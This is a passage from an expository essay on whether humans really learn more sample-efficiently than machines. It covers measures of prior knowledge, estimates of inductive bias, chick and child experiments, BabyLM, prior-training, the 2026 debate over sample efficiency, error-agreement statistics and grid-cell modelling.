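H also doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run. Given the rules of chess, a short program can play perfectly by examining every possible game, although no computer could ever finish the search. Anything that contains the rules therefore has a P close to 1 for chess, including a person who has just read them. AlphaZero contained the rules before its first game, so by this measure it learned almost nothing from its 44 million practice games.

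System B has a similar problem. It solved its task although 400 of the necessary bits came from neither its design nor its training. But if B finds the shortest solution, a very short program can produce that solution by running B on its data. Almost no bits would then be missing, and P and E would add up to at least about 1. B's numbers are possible only if it found a different solution that works equally well, or had some luck. The no-free-lunch argument leads to the same conclusion.

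Chollet left computing out of the formula but suggested that later versions could include the efficient use of computing, time or energy. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) shows one way to account for computing. It sets a limit on computing and looks for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within that limit, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. The length of that program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that a learner with this much computing could extract.

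Researchers can estimate epiplexity by training a network and adding up how far its prediction error at each step exceeds its final error. Data with more structure to learn produce a larger total. This total describes the data, not the learner's priors. But the paper also defines a version that takes an existing model as given, and suggests using it to find out what new data would add to a pretrained language model. A researcher might estimate the value of pretraining by comparing how much structure is left to learn with and without it.

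### Where learning starts and stops

P depends on which moment is chosen as the system's starting point. For a newborn, whatever evolution built in counts as P and everything later counts as E. For an adult starting an ARC puzzle, all earlier learning counts as P. A language model's pretraining can likewise count as P or E, depending on whether the starting point comes after or before it.

Moving the line between P and E makes no difference if the learner absorbs everything at once, because the formula adds the two, but it matters a great deal for evolution. If the initial system were a distant ancestor, E would include useful information that each generation encountered and failed to pass on, repeatedly over millions of years, and human intelligence would look extremely inefficient. If the initial system is a newborn, the only knowledge from evolution that counts is what the genome retained.

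Chollet's definitions start with the individual system. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) reads them the same way and discounts skills that come from natural selection, like other built-in structure. The equivalent for a machine is to count what its designers built in as prior knowledge, but not their years of failed attempts. This treats people and machines alike, but both could owe their apparent efficiency to a very long search that the formula ignores.

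The skill level at which measurement stops also matters. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines one student who learns quickly at first but slows down near 90% mastery, and another who starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Chen argues that defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula doesn't need that assumption, because it fixes a level of skill in advance. But the students' ranking could then depend on the level the tester chose.

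Chen also objects that children learn better than adults in some ways, so the definition implies that intelligence declines with age. The formula makes this problem worse, since an adult who learns something at the same speed as a child usually has a larger P. Chen is wrong, however, to criticize the definition for assuming unlimited data, because Chollet divides by experience so that unlimited data can't produce a high score.

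### A million stored solutions

P includes only knowledge that bears on the task. This is reasonable for a person, whose command of French should not count against them in a visual puzzle. But it also means that P hardly reflects how many ready-made answers a program stores. If a program holds 1,024 solutions of 1,000 bits each, and one of them is right, ten more bits are enough to identify it, so P is about 0.99. With about a million stored solutions, a thousand times as many, the choice takes 20 bits and P falls slightly, to 0.98.

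The program would correctly score low on each of those million tasks, but the formula barely distinguishes a system that knows one task well from one that knows a million. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes an alternative measure that divides by the length of a system's whole description, so all of its knowledge counts against it. This would penalise the store of answers heavily, but it would also penalise the person who knows French. The choice between the two measures matters most for language models, since much of what they know is irrelevant to any given puzzle.

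### Estimates of inductive bias

One way to estimate H for very small objects is to run huge numbers of tiny programs and count what they produce. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) explains that an object the programs produce often probably has low complexity. If one program in 1,024 produces it, the estimate is about ten bits. Larger objects have to be split into blocks, and the complexity of the whole is not simply the sum of the blocks' complexities.

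Akhilan Boopathy and colleagues at MIT took a more practical approach, citing Chollet's idea of generalization difficulty. They consider all the solutions in some broad set that fit the training data, and ask what share of them also work on new cases. The smaller the share, the more inductive bias a learner needs to find a good one:

required bias in bits = −log<sub>2</sub>(share that works on new cases)

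In the oatmeal example, four possibilities fit the six tastings, but only one is right about both remaining bowls. A learner therefore needs log<sub>2</sub>(4) = 2 bits of prior knowledge.

*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calculated upper limits on the bias required for well-known tasks. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) estimated the required bias more directly, once for a very broad set of smooth functions and once for functions that an ordinary neural network learns. The table gives the required bias in bits.

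| Task | Upper limit (2023) | Smooth functions (2024) | Neural networks (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.4 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot characters | 1.8 × 10<sup>145</sup> | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The Omniglot row is the least comparable, because the 2023 version had 20 characters to choose from and the 2024 version had five. Even for the digits, the estimates range from fewer than 40 bits to more than 10<sup>16</sup>. The researchers had warned that the 2023 measure was not meant to be precise. The newer figures have a weakness too, because they are extrapolated. A requirement of 2,568 bits means that one function in 2<sup>2568</sup> would work, which is far too rare to find by sampling. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to the errors of the functions they did sample and extended it to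 errors far lower than any they had seen.

The differences between the last two columns still suggest that choosing an ordinary neural network supplies most of the bias needed for digits, but much less of what is needed to learn a new character from one example. The researchers explain that in the character task, the answer for a new image has to relate to that image in the same way the given labels relate to theirs, and a plain network doesn't have that relationship built in.

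The 2024 paper also estimates how much inductive bias particular networks contribute. For Omniglot, the estimates range from 1,400 to 2,500 bits, with 1,800 for the prototypical network. But the paper calculates them by entering each network's published error rate into the formula, so they are test scores converted to another unit. If a network did better because it had trained on thousands of extra rotated characters, it would appear to have more inductive bias. Chollet's formula requires separating the effects of design from those of training, which these estimates can't do.

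*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) raises the related objection that measuring inductive bias as a single number doesn't show how the bias arises. It instead proposes specific hypotheses about what a training method favours, such as small weights, and estimates how strong each preference is in a real network.

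## Experiments that equalise knowledge or experience

Nobody can calculate how much of a solution a person has before starting a task, but researchers can hold one factor fixed and vary another. They can show an animal and a network the same scenes, limit a language model to the number of words a child hears, or give a prior to only one of two otherwise identical networks. Each design still leaves other differences between the learners.

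### Chicks and networks in the same room

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch and don't need a parent, so researchers can control everything they see. Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white chamber with screens on two opposite walls. For a week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks grow attached to an object they see early in life, a process called imprinting. In the second week, one screen showed an unfamiliar object and the other showed the chick's own object from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The chicks stayed closer to their own object whether the viewpoint was old or new, which suggests that they recognised it.

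Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, gave neural networks the same surroundings as the chicks. They copied the chamber in a video game engine, recorded images from a camera moving around inside it, and trained networks on the images without labels. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart from each network's output, using 11 of the viewpoint ranges, and tested it on the twelfth. Five kinds of convolutional network scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

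Much of a network's score can come from its design. A 34-layer convolutional network with random weights scored 76.1% before training, which added only about four points. A 10-layer network started at 60.1% and reached 88.9%. A 4-layer network started near chance, at 52.5%, and reached 77.2% by learning to treat images close together in time as alike. Without the random-weight scores, the 34-layer network's accuracy would have seemed to come from training in the chamber, when most of it came from the architecture.

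The classifier received labels and learned from both objects at 11 ranges of viewpoint, whereas each chick had seen one object from one range, without labels. Pandey and colleagues therefore also trained networks without labels to reconstruct images of the familiar object, then measured the reconstruction error for both objects. The error was reliably larger for the unfamiliar object in four of five networks. This is weaker evidence than the chicks' choices, because a small average difference over thousands of images doesn't mean that a network would choose correctly on a given trial.

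*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) removed the classifier. Its programs had to move around the virtual chamber themselves and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for curiosity. They came to prefer the object they had been trained with, but tended to recognise it only from familiar viewpoints, while almost all the chicks recognised it from new ones. The chamber's images were enough for a network to learn useful visual features when researchers supplied the movement and the final decision, but not for these programs, which also had to learn to act.

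The amount of experience also differed. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick sees about three million images in its first week, assuming ten images a second and sleep for half the time. The largest training set had 80,000 images, or about four hours of a chick's life. But a later study from the same laboratory reused its images, showing each network 80,000 of them 100 times. That made eight million presentations, more than the estimate for a chick's first week.

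### What chicks bring to the chamber

That later study, *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), tested whether a network could learn to group objects by shape, as chicks do even after growing up with a single object. Transformers with random weights grouped the test objects by colour. After training on simulated views from a chick's chamber, all but the smallest transformer grouped them by shape. When the researchers shuffled the images, no transformer learned to do so. Most also failed to learn it reliably when the camera didn't turn as a chick's head would, or when it jumped from place to place.

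Convolutional networks learned to use shape in all of these conditions except the one with shuffled images. Their built-in assumptions about images let them learn this without the varied views that the transformers needed.

The transformers also had help from the researchers, who trained them on altered copies of the images, including grey and recoloured ones. When the researchers tested each kind of alteration separately on video from cameras worn by adults, only those two led the transformers to group by shape. Without any alterations, the transformers still grouped by colour. Training on recoloured copies in effect teaches a network to ignore colour, so part of the preference for shape came from the researchers.

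Pandey and colleagues then replaced the altered copies with a simulated retina that detected colour only in a small central area, roughly like a human eye. The transformers again learned to group by shape. The simulated retina makes the result more relevant to animals, but it also means that part of the prior comes from the eye. Evolution could give an animal a preference for shape through the design of its eye, without giving its brain any concept of shape.

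Newborns may also have learned from experience before birth. Spelke guessed that waves of activity in the retina might prepare infants to perceive objects. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tested a related idea by training transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks. Early layers became sensitive to the angle of lines and later layers to shape, and each successive layer drew on a wider area of the image. Newborn visual systems have all three features, but the transformers developed none of them when the waves were in random order.

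Pandey and colleagues conclude that genes need not have a central role in organising the visual system. Their experiment shows that this organisation can develop without a built-in plan, but something must still produce the waves and a learning rule that links successive images. The researchers supplied both in the simulation, and genes presumably supply them in an animal. The study also didn't test whether the waves helped a network learn from later experience, which is what matters for sample efficiency.

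Other chick experiments suggest that some knowledge doesn't depend on what a chick sees after hatching. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), researchers raised chicks in a virtual world where objects changed places while hidden. The chicks saw thousands of these impossible events and no normal ones, yet they still behaved as if hidden objects stayed where they were. A learner that only fitted its experience would have learned that hidden objects move. This is better evidence for a prior than a chick's success in an ordinary world, where a fast learner without that prior could also succeed.

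Chicks are not born with everything they need to recognise objects, however. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports that chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed to recognise line drawings of the same objects.

### Video from a child's point of view

Researchers cannot raise a child in a white chamber, so they record what children see in ordinary life. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match the frames with the words that adults were saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's video, it picked the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

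The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours, so the network had far less data than the child. But it received the speech as written words, whereas a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. It could also go through the recordings many times. The result shows that some links between words and objects can be learned from a child's point of view without inborn knowledge of either, but not that children learn them this way.

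Su and colleagues' network was trained on video similar to what children see, but it still scored at chance on a test of intuitive physics. Children might know more physics because they were born with that knowledge or because they have experience that the cameras did not record.

### The BabyLM word limits

For language, researchers can at least match the number of words. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, put human experience at roughly 10 to 100 million words, compared with trillions for large language models. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and the organisers test its grammar and understanding. The higher limit is a rounded estimate of how many words a child has heard by the age of 13.

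In the first year, the best entries scored higher on these tests than some models trained on trillions of words. But developers had designed the entries for such tests, and those tests measure only part of knowing a language. Griffiths and colleagues judge that models limited to human amounts of text are much less impressive overall, and take this as evidence that large language models lack human-like inductive biases.

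Limiting the number of words in the training text does not limit how many times a model can train on them. At first, entrants could train on the same text hundreds of times, and in 2024 the organisers found that scores rose with the computing power used in training. Since 2025, they have allowed at most ten passes through the text. This is still more repetition than a child gets, because most of what a child hears is never repeated word for word.

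The models also lack a child's other experience, such as seeing what people are talking about and getting answers. Entrants gained little from ordering their text from easy to hard, as children might hear it, according to a 2026 post about sample efficiency on the forum LessWrong. BabyLM shows how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount of text, but any remaining gap between models and children could come from priors, other experience or the learning method.

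### A prior installed by training

A cleaner way to measure the effect of a prior is to give it to one of two identical networks. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this for language. A Bayesian model starts with a probability for each possible explanation, and it revises these probabilities as data arrive. Researchers can write down the starting probabilities, called the prior, exactly, which they can't do for the random weights of a network.

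McCoy and Griffiths first defined a prior over artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB", which allows strings such as AB, ABAB and ABABAB. English has a similar pattern in phrases like "under the vase on the table in the library", where prepositions and noun phrases alternate. The prior builds rules from a few basic operations, such as joining and repeating, and gives simpler rules a higher probability.

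They then drew many languages at random from this prior and used them to train the network's starting weights. For each language, they copied the network, trained the copy on some sentences and tested it on others. They used the copy's errors to adjust the original network, so that its next copy would learn that language better. After many languages, the original network had starting weights that let it learn a new language quickly. McCoy and Griffiths call this procedure prior-training.

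A prior-trained network needed nearly as few examples as a Bayesian learner to learn 56 languages it had not practised on, while the same network without prior-training needed about ten times as many. The two networks had the same architecture and learned each test language by the same procedure, so the prior accounts for the difference. The prior-trained network took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days.

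The count of examples leaves out all the sentences from the practice languages. This is reasonable if those sentences stand in for something a learner is born with, but McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that people got their biases this way. The prior also suited the test because the practice and test languages both follow short formal rules, much as EMPA's vocabulary suited its games.

In a harder test, McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The prior-trained network reached 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75, a reliable but tiny difference. With a small network and only about 270,000 words, the difference was larger, 51.2 against 57.4.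 The prior-trained network was also often better at sentences with many levels of repetition, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", the kind of pattern its prior favoured.

Prior-training, like pretraining, happens before the task of interest, but it directly rewards learning quickly. It adjusts a network according to how well a copy does *after* studying something new. Pretraining adjusts a network to predict the general data well, which may make later tasks easier, but only as a side effect. McCoy and Griffiths also tried pretraining, but it did not work well for their purpose. Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed "genome" had a similar limitation, because it gave a network a head start without making it learn faster.

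### Children and a network learn the same categories

In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) matched the task given to children and a neural network. They taught 24 children aged 5 to 7 made-up categories such as "modis", defined by the size, shape or pattern of an object. Each child saw six pairs of objects per category, for six seconds a pair. The experimenter named the category members in one, three or all six of the pairs, and said only "Look at these!" for any others. The child then picked out the members from 12 new objects. An 18-layer convolutional network learned from the same kinds of pairs.

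The researchers also varied how easy the pairs were to compare. For example, the two objects in an easy pair from different categories differed only in the feature that mattered, while those in a hard pair differed in other ways too. The table gives mean scores in percent.

| Defining feature | Pairs | Children, 1 pair named | Network, 1 pair named | Children, 6 pairs named | Network, 6 pairs named |
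|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Easy | 69 | 91 | 100 | 90 |
| Size | Hard | 56 | 100 | 48 | 100 |
| Shape | Easy | 100 | 53 | 96 | 80 |
| Shape | Hard | 79 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Pattern | Easy | 100 | 68 | 100 | 90 |
| Pattern | Hard | 81 | 72 | 82 | 93 |

Either learner can do better, depending on what is tested. With one named pair, the children averaged 90% on the easy pairs and the network 71%, but on the hard pairs the network averaged 77% and the children 72%. Children did best with shape and worst with size, and the network did the reverse. If Qiu and Leong had tested only shape, people would have looked far more efficient than machines. Testing only size would have given the opposite result.

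Several differences between the network and the children remained. The network went through its pairs 200 times, while the children saw each pair once. For pairs without names, the network still received a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category, which the children did not. The children's score was the share of the six category members they found, so a child who picked everything would apparently have scored 100%. The network's score also counted how well it rejected the other six objects.

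The children had also spent years looking at things and learning words, and their preference for shape might come from that experience. Qiu and Leong cite earlier work in which simple networks acquired such a preference from only a few examples, so it need not be inborn. They leave testing a pretrained network to future work. Such a test could show whether visual experience is enough to produce the children's pattern of scores.

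### The 2026 dispute over sample efficiency

In 2026 several writers argued about how much of people's advantage in sample efficiency comes from what they already know. One LessWrong post attributes most of the advantage to unfair comparisons. On this view, evolution and childhood give people what pretraining gives a machine, and a teenager starts learning to drive only after "a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". The post also mentions other factors, including the brain's size and its apparent ability to learn by imagining the results of actions.

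Results from games support both parts of this account. People slowed down when Dubey and colleagues masked the objects in a game, and EMPA learned roughly as quickly as people once it had human-like concepts. Better learning methods have also helped without these concepts. DQN trained on each Atari game for the equivalent of 38 days. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns a model of each game and plans with it, beat the human score in 15 of 26 games after about two hours of play per game. So much of DQN's disadvantage came from its learning method rather than its lack of human knowledge.

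EfficientZero V2 did worst in games where exploration matters most. In *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare, it scored 100, while people scored about 70,000. Prior knowledge seems most useful in such games, because players can use it to decide what to try. Byrnes objects to counting two hours of play as all of the program's practice, since it also learns from imagined moves and from repeated training on old ones. People imagine things too, but they usually stop paying attention to their surroundings while they do, which leaves them less time for new experience. The same objection applies to the chick networks' 100 passes through their images.

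For language, installed priors have closed little of the gap so far. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, has had about 200,000 times as much. McCoy and Griffiths's prior cut the number of examples needed to learn artificial languages by a factor of ten, but it made almost no difference with 8.5 million words of English. The LessWrong post describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a network on patterns from simple simulated grids before giving it text. The network then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. These results are for particular priors, and the one people have may suit human language much better.

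### Whether evolution can explain the gap

Patel rejects the idea that evolution pretrained people, because the genome is far too small to store a pretrained brain. Zador's argument about the genomic bottleneck is similar, but Patel compares the genome with a leading language model, whose weights take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning.

This argument is evidence against a store of inherited facts, but not against a strong inherited prior. A short prior can save a lot of data, as the line of code that counted switches did. McCoy and Griffiths's prior consisted of a few operations and a preference for simple combinations of them, and it cut the number of examples needed by 90%. The learning settings that Patel attributes to evolution are also inductive biases, so he disagrees with the post more about how evolution helped than about whether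 it did.

Patel also argues that if models were only catching up with evolution, they should learn quickly once they have caught up. Yet developers still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. This argument is better because it compares learners who both start with a great deal of knowledge. One possible reason for such a gap, suggested by McCoy and Griffiths's failure with pretraining, is that a network can gain knowledge without getting better at learning.

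But developers want very reliable skills and can afford the examples, so their spending on data does not measure the minimum a model needs. The LessWrong post points out that models can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than people to finish most levels of games it had not seen before. Pretrained models can therefore pick up some new tasks quickly while they work, even if learning through changes to their weights takes far more data.

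### Whether size can explain it

The LessWrong post suggests that people also need less data because their brains are bigger than current models. The brain has about 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest models have weights. Patel replies with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study, which predicts a language model's error from its number of weights N and its amount of training data D:

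error = E + A/N<sup>0.34</sup> + B/D<sup>0.28</sup>

E, A and B are constants. When a developer splits a fixed computing budget optimally between size and data, the term for size is 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the term for data. In an infinitely large network, the term for size would disappear. The term for data could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without increasing the error, so the network would need about 8.5 times less data (1.82<sup>1/0.28</sup>). Patel rounds this to ten, which is tiny compared with a gap of thousands or millions.

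The calculation is right for the networks the formula describes, but those all started with random weights and trained in the usual way. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that a different architecture can change the exponents. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), proposes that extremely large networks would generalise more like people if they trained in unusually big steps on small, diverse datasets. Networks trained that way would also fall outside the formula's range. Error in predicting the next word is also a poor measure of human learning. According to the LessWrong post, language models were already better than people at predicting the next word in 2022.

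### Blind learners and the amount of sensory data

If childhood is a form of pretraining, the amount of data it provides matters. The LessWrong post estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second. A child has been awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12, which gives 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. A large collection of training text has about 40 trillion tokens with roughly 4 bits of information each, or 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. By this estimate, the child has received about 15 times as much information as a model trained on that text, although much of what the child sees is repetitive.

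Byrnes replies that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where they directly need the missing sense. He thinks over 99% of sensory data is visual. If so, a blind child learns about as well as a sighted one from less than a hundredth of the usual sensory data. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

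The experiments with chicks and networks also suggest that the amount of visual data matters little. A transformer could learn to group objects by shape from views of a single object, but only if the views were varied and came in their natural order. Blind people still get varied, continuous experience from touching things, moving around and talking to others.

In 2002 Rachel Mayberry and colleagues reported that deaf adults who had had little access to any language in early childhood did poorly on grammar tests in a language they learned later, while deaf adults who had signed from infancy did well. A child can apparently learn a language well with much less exposure than usual, but not with almost none in the early years.

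Byrnes's example of blind people is effective against the claim that people learn quickly because they have seen so much. It doesn't count against inborn priors, since blind people have those too. If anything, it supports them, because something must make up for the missing data. That could be a strong prior or a better learning method, and the example can't show which.

### A human upbringing for a machine

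Patel argues that self-driving systems have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training. Figures in the LessWrong post allow a rough check. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its system switched on. At an average of 30 miles an hour, those are about 7 million and 330 million hours. A 16-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 93,000 hours, so Waymo's total is about 70 times the teenager's and Tesla's is about 3,600 times.

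Neither ratio measures how much data a car needs. The companies may not train on every mile, and Waymo also uses billions of simulated miles. The network must also be small enough to run on the car's computer, and a smaller network needs more data to reach the same performance. By the post's calculation, Tesla's current computer has room for about 32 billion weights, while the brain has several thousand times as many connections.

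Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's training. But he claims that no known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive from 30 hours of practice, even after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. He argues that if one could, companies would already have used it, because that would have been much easier than what they did.

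The post's author answers that such a system might be too large for a car and would need more computing power, and concedes that some ideas about learning are still missing. They give a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is far more than 30 hours, so part of the gap would remain even if the forecast is correct.

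Nobody has tried the experiment Byrnes describes. The closest equivalent is the embodied test with chicks, in which programs and animals learned in the same room and had to act for themselves. The 2023 programs did worse than the chicks, which fits Byrnes's view. But the chicks had hatched with working eyes, legs and probably some knowledge of objects, so their success could reflect a better prior, a better learning method or both. Repeating the test with programs first trained on simulated retinal waves would show whether that training narrows the gap.

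## When a matching score shows a human-like solution

Even if a person and a machine have had equal experience, they can get the same score in different ways. Suppose two children both get full marks on a multiplication test that goes up to 10 × 10. One has memorised the table, and the other adds the same number repeatedly. The test doesn't distinguish these methods, but asking for 7 × 23 would, because the second child can still work it out by adding, while the first has no memorised answer.

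### Four claims about a match

The statement that a machine performs like a person can stand for four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How built-in knowledge can produce the match |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | Both learners take the same test under comparable conditions | Designers write rules that solve the test, or the training data contain similar problems |
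| Same rate of learning | The amount of practice behind each level of skill, counted from a stated starting point | Designers supply concepts that leave little to learn |
| Same errors | Both learners' answers to each question, corrected for chance agreement | Designers who know which questions people miss build in limits that cause those mistakes |
| Same process | Changes to the task that affect both learners alike, including changes that played no part in designing the machine | Designers copy one part of what people do, and the rest works differently |

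A matching score is often weak evidence that a program solves a task the way people do. EMPA, the game-playing program with a built-in vocabulary of rules, learned most games at a human-like rate, but that doesn't show that people search through the same vocabulary. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, calls it a fallacy to treat agreement between people and a language model as an explanation of how people think. For example, a model might answer that two lines in a famous illusion look unequal because it has read about the illusion, whereas people give that answer because the lines look unequal to them.

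A better test of process is to change the task and see whether both learners respond alike. Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a small video game, which slowed people but not the curiosity-driven program. Even if the program had been as fast as people before the change, this result would have shown that it relied on different information.

### Counting shared mistakes

Two solvers with the same score may fail on different questions. Even if most of their individual answers match, they may not be using the same method, because accurate solvers agree on most questions whatever method they use.

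Suppose a person and a network each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The network should get right about 80% of the 80 pictures the person got right, or 64. It should also miss about 20% of the 20 pictures the person missed, or 4. So the two would agree on about 68 pictures by chance. If each were right 95% of the time, they would agree on about 90.5%.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

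κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance and 1 when it is perfect. The table shows how kappa changes with the number of pictures both solvers miss, if each still gets 80 right.

| Pictures both miss | Pictures on which they agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 12 | 84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

This calculation counts two solvers as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if one calls a bear a dog and the other calls it a chair. If a third of the pictures are badly blurred, any two solvers will also tend to miss those, which can raise kappa even if they solve the task differently. It therefore helps to compare the kappa between the machine and a person with the kappa between two people who saw the same pictures.

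In 2020, image-recognition networks did poorly by this standard. Their errors agreed with people's only slightly more than chance would predict, while networks with very different designs made many of the same errors as one another. One network with a brain-inspired design had ranked as the best model of the primate visual system, but its errors were no more human-like than an ordinary network's. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks trained on much larger collections of images had narrowed the gap, though people's errors still matched other people's more closely than the networks' did.

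### Differences that come from the test

A mismatch can mislead as well. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. An English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants look longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which shows that they know something about gravity, but they still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy.

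Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for such limits, and describes three ways to do this. Researchers can give the machine a human limit, give people one of the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each when the same task would not be fair to both. A study need not do all three.

His example of a human limit concerns adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. People can't see many of the alterations, and researchers had taken this as a sign that networks process images very differently. But the network receives exact pixel values, while a person sees the picture on a screen through an imperfect eye. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a simple model of the retina in front of several networks and searched for alterations that still fooled them. The alterations had to add dog-like features to make those networks classify a cat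 as a dog, and people who saw the altered picture briefly were also more likely to call it a dog.

Firestone describes patterns of visual noise that networks confidently label as familiar things, such as a crossword puzzle. People see only stripes and swirls. However, the networks were limited to a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of list and made them choose, people picked the network's label more often than chance.

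The third method helped with a study of cropped photographs. As the visible patch shrank, people's accuracy fell abruptly at a certain size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. Shimon Ullman and colleagues had concluded that people, unlike networks, rely on small, indivisible features. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing a network instead, the network's accuracy also fell abruptly.

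Fair tests can also confirm that people and machines differ. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. The shapes were easy to see, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so Firestone concluded that these networks lacked something people have. That conclusion applies only to those networks, because Funke and colleagues found that a larger one, pretrained on photographs, could get over 90% right on every problem of this kind.

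Firestone's conditions remove obstacles to showing knowledge, but they don't equalise the knowledge itself. A comparison between an adult and a network trained from scratch could satisfy all three, even though the adult has had decades of experience.

### Standards that people do not meet

Some critics compare machines with an idealised person. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation", meaning that people exaggerate human abilities and then fault other minds for falling short. He finds it in four common criticisms of deep neural networks: they need too much data, adversarial images fool them, nobody can understand their decisions, and they earn rewards without solving the intended problem.

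Buckner replies that people have much the same weaknesses. They often can't explain their own decisions correctly, and they exploit loopholes in reward schemes. Some of a network's odd answers to adversarial images may even be right, because the altered pixels can contain real statistical clues to what a picture shows.

Critics point out that AlphaGo's networks played over 100 million games against versions of themselves, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000. Buckner replies, much as Hernandez-Garcia did about the child and the giraffe, that seeing one object from many angles gives a person many examples. This argument works better for recognising objects than for Go. Seeing a Go board from another angle adds little, and even if each of Lee's games counted as a hundred, AlphaGo would still have had 20 times as many. But a count of Lee's own games leaves out what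 he learned from teachers and from centuries of writing about the game.

Buckner's argument supports testing people as strictly as machines. Without such a test, a critic who faults a network for being inconsistent or easily fooled is comparing its measured performance with an assumption about how people would perform. Buckner doesn't claim that exposing the bias proves networks think like people.

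### Grid cells and the choice of outputs

A machine can resemble the brain because its designers built in the resemblance, perhaps without intending to. The best-documented case concerns the brain's sense of position. A place cell is usually active when an animal is at one or a few particular spots. A grid cell is active at many spots, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Animals can track their position by adding up their own movements, which is called path integration.

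From 2018 onwards, several teams trained neural networks on path integration and reported that some of the networks' units came to resemble grid cells. This seemed to explain why brains have such cells. If a network trained only to track its position develops them, they may be the natural solution to that problem.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training over 11,000 networks. Each network received the velocity of a simulated animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide and had to report the animal's position. The researchers varied the architecture, the training settings and the output code (the form in which the network reports position). They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one of its units scored high enough for grid-like activity. Most of the networks tracked position to within 10 centimetres,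 but few met even this generous standard.

Whether the networks developed grids depended on how their outputs were coded. Networks that output plain coordinates developed none, and neither did those whose outputs imitated simple place cells, each most active at one spot and less active further away. Grids appeared reliably only when each output was active around one spot and its activity fell below zero in a surrounding ring.

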